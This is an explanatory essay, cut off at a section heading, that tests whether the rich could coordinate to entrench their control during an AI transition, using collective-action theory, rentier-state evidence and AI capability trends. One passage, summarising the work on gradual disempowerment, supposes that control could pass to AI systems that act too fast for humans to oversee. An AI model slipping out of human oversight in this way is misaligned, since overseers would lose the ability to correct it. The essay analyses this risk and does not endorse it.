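# Could the rich act together to entrench their control in an AI transition, and would a fast transition stop them?

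## What is the fear, and what is the argument that the rich could not carry it out?

An AI transition is a shift to an economy in which AI systems do most of the work that people now do for pay. One fear about it concerns power more than poverty. Income would flow to the owners of AI systems, data centres and other productive property, and people who live by their labour would lose their bargaining power with employers and governments. The owners could then use their position to entrench their control. A common reply is that the rich are too divided to act together, and that a fast transition would be over before they had organised.

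### From wages to capital

Capital means the things people build to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that pays for them. Until now capital has needed labour, because a lorry needs a driver and a law firm's offices earn nothing without lawyers. Machines have replaced particular kinds of work many times, and workers have moved to tasks the machines could not do. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and ranks global problems, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI differs because it could automate many kinds of labour at once. If it does, displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move to.

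If an AI system can do an accountant's work for $5,000 a year, firms have little reason to pay a human more than that, so either the wage falls towards $5,000 or the job disappears. The firm's owners keep part of the saving, the company renting out the AI takes part, and customers get some of it through lower prices if firms compete. The accountant gets none of it as pay. If this happened across most occupations, a smaller share of national income would go to wages and a larger share to owners. The displaced population is the people who can no longer earn a living from their labour because AI does their work more cheaply.

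Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich person today can easily buy a factory but struggles to hire a brilliant workforce, because talent is scarce and hard for outsiders to recognise, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed, and it was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. If an AI system could do first-rate engineering, anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of it. Talented outsiders would then lose their usual way of overtaking richer rivals.

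Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates and extends this argument before answering it. If everyone can consult equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns roughly the same rate of return. Someone who enters the transition with a thousand times a neighbour's savings still has a thousand times as much after both have grown a hundredfold. The gap would widen if the neighbour had to live off the savings. Wealth could also become more unequal in the years just before everyone has such advisers, because shares in AI companies may rise far faster than everything else.

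### Why lost wages could mean lost power

A strike works because the employer needs people's labour, so strikes would lose their power if AI did the work. Governments depend on labour too. They tax wages, and they need soldiers, officials and an educated workforce to keep up with rival states. On the account that Alexander summarises, this dependence helped turn rich countries into democracies, because the skilled, mobile workers they needed grew strong enough to demand the vote and then a share of the wealth. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies supplied most government revenue, governments would lose their self-interested reason to keep the public healthy, productive and content.

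Large undertakings have also needed the consent of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Workers can refuse, leak or resign, so leaders have a reason to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce could go ahead without persuading them.

The displaced would not necessarily go hungry. A government could pay a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, and in a very rich economy even a tiny share of output might be enough for them to live comfortably. But recipients would have no way to respond if the people funding the payment decided to cut it.

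Entrenchment means making a group's wealth and political control hard to reverse by votes, taxes, strikes or revolt. Replacing workers with machines makes strikes ineffective, and it weakens revolt if machines also take over policing and fighting. But people who lose their jobs can still vote, including for higher taxes. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would step in, and suggests that voters who reject wealth taxes today might be less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

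Such a tax could work even if it were modest. In the notation of the economist Thomas Piketty, *r* is the yearly return on capital and *g* is the yearly growth of the economy. If an owner reinvests everything, the fortune's size relative to the economy changes by a factor of (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) each year. If both rates are 5 percent, its relative size stays the same. If a tax cuts the owner's return to 3 percent while the economy still grows at 5, its relative size halves about every 36 years. Ordinary democratic means can therefore undo even a huge initial lead in wealth, provided they still function, so the fear depends on whether the rich could disable them.

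### The reply

Disabling votes and taxes would seem to require many people to cooperate, and the argument that the rich could not do it starts from there. Alexander imagines a world in which several AI companies are in a stalemate, or many smaller institutions run freely available AI. In such a world, he writes, "nobody can get a coalition of 51% of powerful actors" to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. 80,000 Hours is much more worried than Alexander, but it similarly accepts that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, since they might otherwise lose out to their rivals.

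Even people who agree on a goal can fail to pursue it. In a collective action problem, all members of a group gain if enough of them contribute, but each does better by letting others contribute instead. A billionaire benefits from the repeal of a tax whether or not he paid for the campaign against it, so he is tempted to free ride, or let others pay for a benefit he shares.

The last ingredient is speed. A fast transition takes months to a few years, and a slow one takes decades. Written out, the reply has four premises:

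1. Entrenchment requires joint action by a large part of the wealthy elite, meaning people whose fortunes are large enough to buy political influence.
2. Ideology, nation, ethnic group and faith divide these people.
3. Joint action among divided people takes time.
4. A fast transition leaves too little of it.

If all four premises hold, a fast transition would be over before the rich could entrench themselves. The next sections test each premise in turn.

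The first matters most, because divisions among the rich protect nobody if the rich can entrench their control without agreeing. Alexander's remark supports it only in part, because he was talking about a coup, which is the most demanding case. In the same essay he says that powerful advocates of a wealth tax are "already fighting pretty hard" for one and losing, so wealth can evidently survive a political challenge without a majority coalition of the powerful behind it.

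His version also doesn't need premises 3 and 4, but it does need the divisions to be too deep for time to heal. The version that relies on speed assumes less, only that the rich would be slow to come to terms, but it gives no reassurance about a slow transition, in which they would have decades to do so. It also assumes that speed handicaps the rich more than everyone else. But 80,000 Hours warns that speed could weaken voters too, because progress could become so fast that elections happen too rarely to have much influence.

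### How concentrated wealth and political money are now

The difficulty of acting together depends partly on how many people have to join in, and "the rich" can mean a few hundred people or a few million. In *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) uses data from Realtime Inequality to put the top 1 percent's share of US wealth at 38.3 percent, up from 23.2 percent in 1979. Most of the rise went to the top 0.01 percent. He says the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list own about 4 percent of US wealth.

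That last figure is less reliable than the others. Krugman gives no source for it, and it is hard to reconcile with another estimate in the same post. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick find that some 3 million wealthy small-business owners hold more than thirteen times the wealth of the Forbes 400. If the Forbes 400 hold 4 percent, those owners hold more than 52 percent, well above what Krugman says the entire top 1 percent owns. The estimates probably come from different years or measure wealth differently, so the 4 percent figure is only precise enough to be read as "a few percent."

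Political giving is far more concentrated than wealth. Krugman reports that 300 billionaires made 19 percent of reported federal campaign contributions in 2024. His figure comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* analysis by Baker and Rich, *The Scale of Billionaires' Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics*, which counts the billionaires together with their immediate families. They gave more than $3 billion, either directly or through political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections. Five presidential elections earlier, before the Supreme Court lifted many limits on campaign money in 2010, the billionaire share was 0.3 percent. The 2024 total is probably too low because it leaves out groups that need not disclose their donors.

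The 100 wealthiest Americans alone covered about 7.5 percent of the cost of the 2024 federal elections, up from a quarter of 1 percent in 2000, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*. Welch (2026), in *Billionaires Buying Elections*, written for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, counts over $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families towards the 2026 midterms by 28 August. The previous midterm record, set in 2022, was $1 billion.

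Baker and Rich report evidence both for and against treating this money as joint action. In the 2022 race for governor of Illinois, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin spent $50 million on one Republican. Richard Uihlein, the founder of a shipping supplies company, backed a rival Republican, who won the primary but lost to JB Pritzker, a Democratic billionaire who had put $152 million of his own money into the contest. Billionaires supplied 87 percent of the money in that election and spent much of it opposing one another. Two years later, in Montana, at least 64 billionaires gave directly to the Republican Senate candidate Tim Sheehy, who won and later co-sponsored a proposal to abolish the estate tax. Baker and Rich note that taxes motivate many of the large donations to both parties. This counts against premise 2, since people who disagree about who should govern can still agree on how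 much they themselves should be taxed.

### Where the transition stands in late 2026

AI capability is growing fast. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in the two years between congressional elections.

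The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

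A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Performance on messy real work is the better guide to worker displacement, and AI has much further to go there.

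Forecasts cover both fast and slow transitions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI system will probably arrive in 2027 that is so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. In an older survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of it automating every occupation only by 2116. Those two dates should be close together, so neither deserves much trust.

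Mass displacement of workers has not happened. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports US unemployment of 4.0 percent. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Manufacturing still grew, helped by heavy investment in AI. The unemployment rate could miss some displacement because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. But that is well under 1 percent of American workers, and retirement or lower immigration can also shrink the labour force. Hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year before.

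## Does entrenchment require the rich to coordinate at all?

People acting separately can produce a result that none of them planned. This casts doubt on Premise 1, that the rich can entrench themselves only if a large part of them act together. Suppose a government announces a new tax on profits. One firm cancels a factory, another builds it abroad, and a third waits a year to see what happens. The firms haven't spoken to one another, but investment falls, which gives the government a good reason to drop the tax.

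Owners could gain power without planning to, through their control of investment, a change in where the state gets its money, or competition that pushes institutions to replace people with AI.

### Investors who leave one by one

A government in a market economy needs private firms to invest but can't order them to. This gives firms a political advantage that the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "the privileged position of business" in *Politics and Markets* (1977). *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates the idea with the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a car factory.

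The sociologist Fred Block worked out the mechanism in the same year, in an essay that Jacobin has since reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Governments depend on a healthy economy because it supplies their tax revenue and because voters punish them for unemployment. The economy's health depends largely on what Block calls business confidence, the sum of each owner's private judgement about whether a country is a good place to invest.

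Block writes that conspiracies against a left-wing government are "basically superfluous", because owners looking after their own profits do enough damage. Suppose such a government wins an election on a promise of higher wages and better public services. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise their prices to protect their profits, so inflation rises, and investors move money abroad. If the government then controls prices, imports and currency exchange, owners have even less reason to invest. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government either abandons its programme or loses power.

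Block drew this sequence from several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende. He grants that such cases usually also involve a hostile press and some real conspiracy, so they can't show whether investors' separate decisions would have been enough.

The threat to stop investing also has less force in major wars and depressions. In a major war, the government controls the flow of capital, and military orders keep factories busy. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so owners have little left to withhold, while voters are demanding action. Block argues that the state's role grew most in these periods and in the rebuilding after wars. An AI transition could displace workers and lower wages, as a depression does, while money poured into data centres. Owners would then have a great deal to withhold just when voters most wanted redistribution. A government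 that treated AI as a wartime mobilisation would be harder to threaten.

### When taxes can still fall on capital

Even in normal times, investors can't block every tax. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) uses a formal model to test the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the owners of wealth. It concludes that, once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

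One tax that can achieve this falls on the profits that owners take out for themselves and exempts the profits they reinvest. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, investments return 10 percent a year, and the tax rate is 50 percent. If she takes the money out now, she has $50 to spend. If she reinvests it, the full $100 grows to $110, and she has $55 to spend after tax next year. She still gains 10 percent by waiting, exactly as she would with no tax. For any constant tax rate *t* and return *r*, what she can spend next year, divided by what she could spend now, is

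(1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) / (1 − *t*) = 1 + *r*

The tax rate cancels out. The owner can consume only half as much, but investing is as attractive as before.

This changes if she expects the tax before it arrives. With no tax this year and a 50 percent tax next year, she can spend $100 now or $55 later, so she takes the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein find the same exception in their model, where redistributive policies that don't reduce investment once in force still reduce it while people anticipate them.

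Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, argue that this result holds even when owners can move their money abroad. Under a stable tax on uninvested profits, the state in effect puts up part of the money for each investment and takes the same part of the proceeds. The owner earns the same percentage on the money she puts in as she would elsewhere, so she has no reason to move it abroad. On their account, open borders further limit taxes on capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

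That condition could matter a great deal in an AI transition. Investors could see that displaced voters might want higher taxes, and could hold back investment before any politician proposed one. A government could avoid the wait by imposing a tax overnight, but investors would then wonder when it would do so again.

Governments also have to find the profits they want to tax. *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies* starts from the problem that people can easily hide foreign earnings from the tax authorities at home. Standard theory suggests that a small country open to foreign capital should not tax capital invested within its borders either, because the cost would fall on workers and others who can't leave. The paper tries to explain why taxes on capital income have survived anyway.

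*Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) has the best evidence here on how much investors move policy. In 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984, low business investment went together with cuts in corporate taxes, especially during economic crises. But the response was relatively small, and Swank concludes that governments had choices. Investors seem to have influenced tax policy without dictating it. The data are old, though, and come from economies in which firms still needed workers.

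Lindblom thought that governments could escape the problem by guaranteeing firms' profits in return for control over their decisions, much as the United States does with defence contractors. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agreed that such contractors accept a high degree of control, but noted that many have no other customer. Firms with other markets would demand far more money to give up their independence. By the same reasoning, an AI company that sells to the whole world would cost a government more to control than one that depends on government contracts.

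### A state that can live without taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and power, compares future AI economies with oil states to support the worry that a government funded by AI companies would neglect its people. A rentier state is one whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it has little need to tax its people and gains little extra revenue from better schools. No billionaire would have to ask for the same neglect in an AI economy, because each finance ministry would look after its main source of income.

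Moore, in the *International Political Science Review*, calls the underlying idea a "fiscal contract": states that depend on broad taxation tend towards accountable, representative government. He presents it as a proposition that other researchers have explored, and calls his own summary very crude. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, its defenders cite Centeno's (1997) account of nineteenth-century Peru, which earned so much from exporting guano, a natural fertiliser, that it could neglect its tax system. One of the taxes it abolished had fallen hardest on the poor, so many Peruvians may have welcomed the change, even though people can lose leverage over a government when it stops taxing them.

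Rich countries are still far from this position. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to the essays. Oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Norway is also the best-known counterexample. It has a great deal of oil and is still a well-run democracy, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person. The essays reply that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This reply weakens the essays' case about today's rich democracies, because they too would enter the transition with working institutions. Still, Norway gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than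 oil, and most of its adults can earn a living, so it is weak evidence about a democracy in which hardly anyone can.

*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, its example of failure, but the two seem to differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, as one critic in the discussion of the essays objects. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. From 1995 to 2014 each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison the essays quote, argue that rulers provide welfare when they need it to survive in power. How a government treats its people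 evidently depends on more than resource income. It also matters whether the people can threaten the government, and they may lose that ability if AI replaces soldiers and police.

Another critic thinks these economic pressures are weak and slow, and expects coups, propaganda and lobbying to do more harm. The essays' defenders answer that coups and lobbying become easier once the population has no economic role. If so, the unplanned loss of leverage would also mean that fewer people have to cooperate in a deliberate seizure of power.

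Oil income strengthens whoever controls the government, so the comparison with oil states leaves open whether the rich would gain. A government that no longer needed its citizens could tax the AI companies heavily or seize them, and its officials would then hold the power. Owners would be in a strong position only if the government depended on them. If three companies paid half of a country's taxes, each could threaten to leave without the others' consent.

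### Competition that replaces people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from governments to the economy and culture. They think these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without people and so have to meet at least some of their needs. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, most people would lose influence as workers and as customers.

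Competition would bring this about even if nobody wanted it. A bank that has staff check every decision its AI makes loses business to a bank that doesn't. A country that insists on human commanders may fall behind a rival that lets AI take over. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but would lose ground by slowing down alone. The pressure grows as people stop training for work they expect AI to take, because employers then have fewer humans to choose from.

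Inside the state, Kulveit and colleagues single out taxation, the law and the security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow a government that has mistreated their communities. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. A government that used AI systems for these jobs would need to worry less about what these people would tolerate.

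The obvious remedies could make matters worse. A basic income leaves its recipients dependent on whoever funds it, and companies that have grown rich by automating can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on automation.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, describe a similar process in a single market. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A journalist or researcher who produces something useful therefore struggles to get paid for it, while a company with enough computing power and capital can collect such work from millions of people and profit from it. AI makes extracting that value easier, so wealth flows towards the largest firms without any agreement among them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that producers form organisations to bargain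 with AI companies on their behalf. In this market the producers are the ones who need to coordinate, and their divisions help the owners even if the owners are largely divided too.

Neither paper measures how strong these pressures are. Nobody can yet test the full claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because no state has ever been able to run without people; rentier states are the closest comparison. Voters might respond before the process goes far, for instance by requiring human judges or limiting police use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have so that societies can react in time, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

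The rich might lose power too, which is a deeper problem for anyone who fears them in particular. Kulveit and colleagues worry that decisions could become too fast and complicated for humans to oversee, so that control passes to AI systems. An owner could then be enormously wealthy on paper but decide very little. But many heirs already control fortunes without working, because they can pay others to carry out their wishes. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the rich could keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, but otherwise competition would disempower the rich too.

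### Acts that do need agreement

These unplanned processes could make strikes useless and taxes on capital harder to raise, but none of them overturns an election. Full entrenchment requires deliberate acts, some of which need more people than others.

Fighting a tax takes the fewest people. One billionaire can pay for a whole campaign, as JB Pritzker did in Illinois, although money doesn't guarantee a win. California's 2026 tax vote is a more direct test. Overturning the result after losing is far harder, because election officials, judges and the security forces would all have to go along with it, and wealthy opponents could pay for lawyers, newspapers and protests against it. Alexander's remark about a coalition of 51 percent of the powerful fits this case well.

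Keeping police and soldiers loyal is difficult for a similar reason. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has to consider who will be in charge next month. If powerful people are openly backing the other side, refusing looks safer. So as long as humans do the enforcing, divisions among the rich give the public some protection.

Keeping rivals short of computing power could take much less agreement, because a small number of AI companies, chip makers and governments control most of what is needed. A pact among them would still be fragile, because each could profit by selling to rivals the others had shut out. A government could overcome this problem by banning such sales, at least within its own territory.

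Because capital can move across borders, the need to cooperate falls mainly on the governments that want to tax it. They would have to agree on rates or share information about who owns what. *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies* points out that even a group of countries that did this would face the same pressure as a single country, since capital could still leave the group. Owners can benefit without coordinating, because one attractive low-tax country is enough. But they would need to coordinate to secure their control everywhere, since a rival state could seize their property or support their opponents.

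The table sorts these tasks by how much agreement they need among the rich. The placements are judgement calls, based on the assumption that humans still staff the courts, police and armed forces.

| Agreement needed | Task | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Discouraging a tax rise by investing less or investing elsewhere | A stable tax on uninvested profits; war or depression |
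| Nobody's | Making strikes ineffective by replacing workers | Limits on automation that rival countries also accept |
| Nobody's | Reducing the state's dependence on taxpayers | Strong democratic institutions that predate the AI revenue |
| One actor | Paying for a campaign against a tax | Donors on the other side; voters who aren't persuaded |
| One actor | Threatening to leave a state that relies on one company's taxes | Competitors ready to take the company's place |
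| A few large actors | Keeping rivals short of computing power | A supplier that breaks ranks |
| Most of the rich | Overturning a national election result | Wealthy opponents, judges and election officials |
| Most of the rich | Keeping police and soldiers loyal against mass opposition | Refusals, encouraged by powerful people on the other side |
| Most of the rich, in several countries | Securing control across rival states | Any state that gains by breaking the agreement |

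Premise 1 is therefore too broad. Divisions among the rich are a serious obstacle to overturning elections, suppressing revolt with human forces, or securing control across rival countries. They are a weaker obstacle to cornering computing power, and almost no obstacle to the loss of bargaining power that follows when investors, governments and firms each pursue their own interests.

That loss would not fully entrench the rich while elections still worked. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result implies that once voters had a well-designed tax in force, they could keep it without driving investment away. The rich would most need to coordinate if voters were about to bring such a tax into force and ordinary campaigning had failed to stop them.

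## Why do groups fail to act even when their members want the same thing?

Suppose voters are about to approve a wealth tax. Every rich person in the country wants to stop it, and they have no quarrels over party, nation or religion. They could still fail to fund a campaign against it, because each would rather someone else paid. This free riding is an obstacle to joint action even without the divisions in premise 2. How serious it is depends heavily on how many people hold the wealth.

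### A benefit that nobody can be left out of

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Much of what groups want is a public good, which he defines as a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of the group once one member enjoys it. The defeat of a wealth tax, for example, is a public good for everyone who would have paid it.

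In a large group, one contribution barely changes the outcome, so a self-interested member keeps his money. If every member reasons this way, the group goes without something they all wanted and could easily have afforded together.

Olson argues that loyalty is not enough to solve this problem. He notes that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though modern states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and everyone needs the law and order they provide. But people do give small sums to charities and political campaigns that would manage without their money, so his argument better explains why large groups raise too little than why they would raise nothing.

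Olson applied the same reasoning to the rich, disagreeing with Karl Marx, who had expected the owners of capital to act together as a class. Olson argued that a businessman benefits from a pro-business government whether or not he helped it win, so the rational course is to "ignore his class interests" and look after his own affairs.

Olson's evidence came from American business lobbies in the middle of the twentieth century. About 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half its money. The association spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics, but business as a whole could not stop the growth of welfare programmes or of taxes that rise with income. Single industries with a few large firms did much better at winning tariffs and tax loopholes. As Olson recognised, a loophole for one industry also attracts less opposition than a fight over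 the entire tax system, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

### Who would pay to stop a wealth tax?

Small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Olson shows this with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the cost of the campaign, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. He is better off paying the entire cost himself than going without if

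*F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C*/*V*

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test. In an "intermediate" group no member does, but the group is small enough that members can notice who is contributing. A "latent" group is so large that one member's refusal to contribute makes no noticeable difference to anyone else.

In an invented example, a government proposes a one-off tax of 5 percent on large fortunes, and a $400 million campaign would cut the chance of the tax passing by 20 percentage points. Each person who would owe the tax can then expect the campaign to save them 1 percent of their wealth (20 percent of 5 percent). For anyone with more than $40 billion, that is more than $400 million, so they would do better to pay for the whole campaign than to let it fail.

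Now suppose 10,000 people hold the wealth instead, with $40 million each. Together they have $400 billion and would gain $4 billion, ten times what the campaign costs. But each would gain only $400,000, so none of them would pay $400 million alone.

Asking each of them to give $40,000 doesn't remove the problem. If the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, one person's $40,000 cuts the chance of the tax by 0.002 percentage points. The tax would cost that person $2 million, so the donation is worth $40 to them. That is a tenth of a cent for each dollar they give, even though the group as a whole gains $10 per dollar.

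The same $400 billion produces very different incentives as fewer people hold it:

| Who holds the $400 billion | Each person's expected gain | An equal share of the cost | Would anyone pay alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people with $40 million each | $400,000 | $40,000 | No |
| 100 people with $4 billion each | $40 million | $4 million | No |
| 8 people with $50 billion each | $500 million | $50 million | Yes, if nobody else would |

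These figures assume that donors care only about their expected wealth and know what a campaign will achieve. Real donors, such as those who faced California's 2026 tax vote, know much less.

The last row has an "if" because each of the eight would still prefer another to pay. If they had to decide at the same moment without talking, there is an equilibrium in which each stays out with a probability of about 97 percent, leaving a 77 percent chance that nobody pays. Olson accepts that a privileged group can fail like this, but thinks its members are unlikely to keep making the mistake forever. Eight people can also call one another and agree to pay $50 million each.

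Even a donor who pays alone will spend too little from the group's point of view. Someone with an eighth of the group's wealth stops when another dollar would bring the group less than $8, because his own share would be less than a dollar. So he passes up spending that would bring the group $5 or $6 for every dollar. Once he has paid, people with smaller fortunes have little reason to add anything. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The largest donor could threaten to stop, but the threat is hard to believe because he would lose more than anyone else.

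Large groups can still act if they give members a private reason to contribute, which Olson calls a selective incentive. In 1925 the Illinois branch of the Farm Bureau, a lobby for American farmers, had a tenth fewer members than its Iowa counterpart, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Olson credits businesses that the Illinois branch controlled. Some of its insurance companies sold only to members, so farmers joined for the insurance and their fees also paid for lobbying. A political group could attract people who have $40 million in much the same way, by offering them business contacts or dinners with ministers.

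Wealth defence is the political and legal effort that rich people make to protect their property and income from taxation or seizure. Free riding doesn't weaken this effort when they act individually, because someone who spends $40,000 on a tax lawyer keeps all the savings. The 10,000 may therefore put much more effort into avoiding the tax than into defeating it.

### How the size of an elite changes its power

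Olson's calculation takes the effect of a campaign as given. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) makes that effect depend on how much everyone spends, and models a repeated contest between the elite and the rest of the population.

In their model, a small elite of *M* people faces a much larger number of citizens. The citizens want a competitive labour market, which pays workers the full value of what they produce. The elite want rules that hold wages down and let the elite keep the difference. In each period, every member of the elite decides separately how much to spend on de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force rather than legal office. The spending could go on lobbying, bribes or armed men.

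If each of the elite's *M* members spends *θ*, the elite's power is *φMθ*, where *φ* is the amount of power a dollar buys. The citizens' power is partly random, because when a large population will organise is hard to predict. In a democracy they also get a fixed advantage, *η*. The stronger side chooses the economic rules for this period and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

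Citizens can spend money on power too, but in equilibrium they spend nothing, because each has too little to gain. A member of the elite has much more at stake. When the country is not a democracy, he keeps spending until

*φ* × *f*(*φMθ*) × (Δ*R* + *β*Δ*V*) = 1

The 1 on the right is the cost of another dollar. The first two terms on the left give the extra chance of winning that the dollar buys. *f* describes how likely the contest is to be close enough for a little more power to decide it. The bracket is his personal gain from a win. Δ*R* is his extra income this period, and *β*Δ*V* is the value to him today of starting the next period outside a democracy. If the country is already a democracy, the term inside *f* becomes *φMθ* − *η*, because the elite must first overcome the citizens' advantage.

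The size of the elite matters mainly through Δ*R*. In the slides for *Political Economy Lecture 9*, Acemoglu (2019) writes this term as a total gain divided by *M*, so doubling the size of the elite halves what each member wins. Suppose control is worth $100 billion this year to the elite as a whole, and ignore later years. With ten members, each stands to gain $10 billion, so spending another $1 million is worthwhile for a member if it raises the elite's chance of control by at least 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 members, each stands to gain $10 million, and the same $1 million would have to raise that chance by at least 10 percentage points.

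Each extra dollar adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so members of the larger elite stop spending sooner. In the simplest version of the model, where money buys as much power in a democracy as outside one, a larger elite spends less in total and wins less often. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this result isn't general, because under other assumptions about costs, the larger number of contributors could make up for the smaller contributions.

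Democracy may also protect the citizens less than it seems. In the simplest version of the model, each member of the elite spends an extra *η*/(*φM*) in a democracy, which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. The elite then get their preferred economic rules as often as they would without democracy. If the citizens' advantage is somewhat larger, the elite have more to fear from democracy, so they spend more to avoid it and win more often. If the advantage is large enough, the elite may stop spending, and democracy then becomes permanent.

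The exact cancellation depends on assumptions such as that giving another dollar to political causes is the same burden to a donor however much he has already given. How members respond to their personal stakes depends less on such assumptions. Low wages would matter less to owners whose AI systems had replaced their workers, but the same reasoning applies if the elite want to avoid a tax. The model also assumes that every member of the elite has the same political preferences, so they never have to decide what to spend the money on.

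### Waiting to be sure of the others

A free rider would rather not contribute even if he knew that everyone else would. In an assurance problem, each person is willing to contribute only if he is sure enough that the others will. The group can fail because its members doubt one another, even though none of them wants to free ride.

Suppose the law limits each of the eight donors to $50 million. The $400 million campaign now needs all of them, so nobody can free ride, and if one refuses, the others' money is wasted. A donor who pays risks $50 million to gain $500 million, so paying makes sense only if there is at least a 10 percent chance that all seven others will pay. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 72 percent likely to do so. Eight people who all want the campaign could let it fail if each thought the others were only 60 percent likely to pay.

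Free riders need a punishment or a private reward before they will contribute, but donors who fear that too few others will give may only need reassurance. A lawyer could hold everyone's money and return it if the total fell short, so nobody would risk losing money by paying first.

Olson considered a similar scheme, in which members pledge money but the group drops the project unless nearly everyone pledges. He thought it would fail in a large group. If the project can go ahead despite a few refusals, each member hopes to be one of those who refuse. If it needs everyone, each member can hold out for a bribe. Holdouts are easier to manage with eight donors, because there are few people to satisfy and $4 billion of gains to share.

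The model in Acemoglu and Robinson can also produce something close to an assurance problem. When the citizens' advantage is large and the other members spend nothing, a member who spends a little has no chance of winning. If the others are already spending heavily, his money might decide the contest. No spending and heavy spending can therefore both be stable, so whether democracy becomes permanent may depend on what people expect.

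Assurance that others will join matters more for dangerous acts than for donations. Suppose that helping to overturn an election would bring a billionaire $10 billion if it worked and cost him his whole $50 billion fortune if it failed. He would have to be more than 83 percent sure of success before joining. Being rich doesn't remove the doubt, because success depends on judges, officers and other wealthy people whose cooperation he can't replace with his own money. He also has to sound them out without giving himself away to those who would refuse.

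### How long rivals can keep a deal

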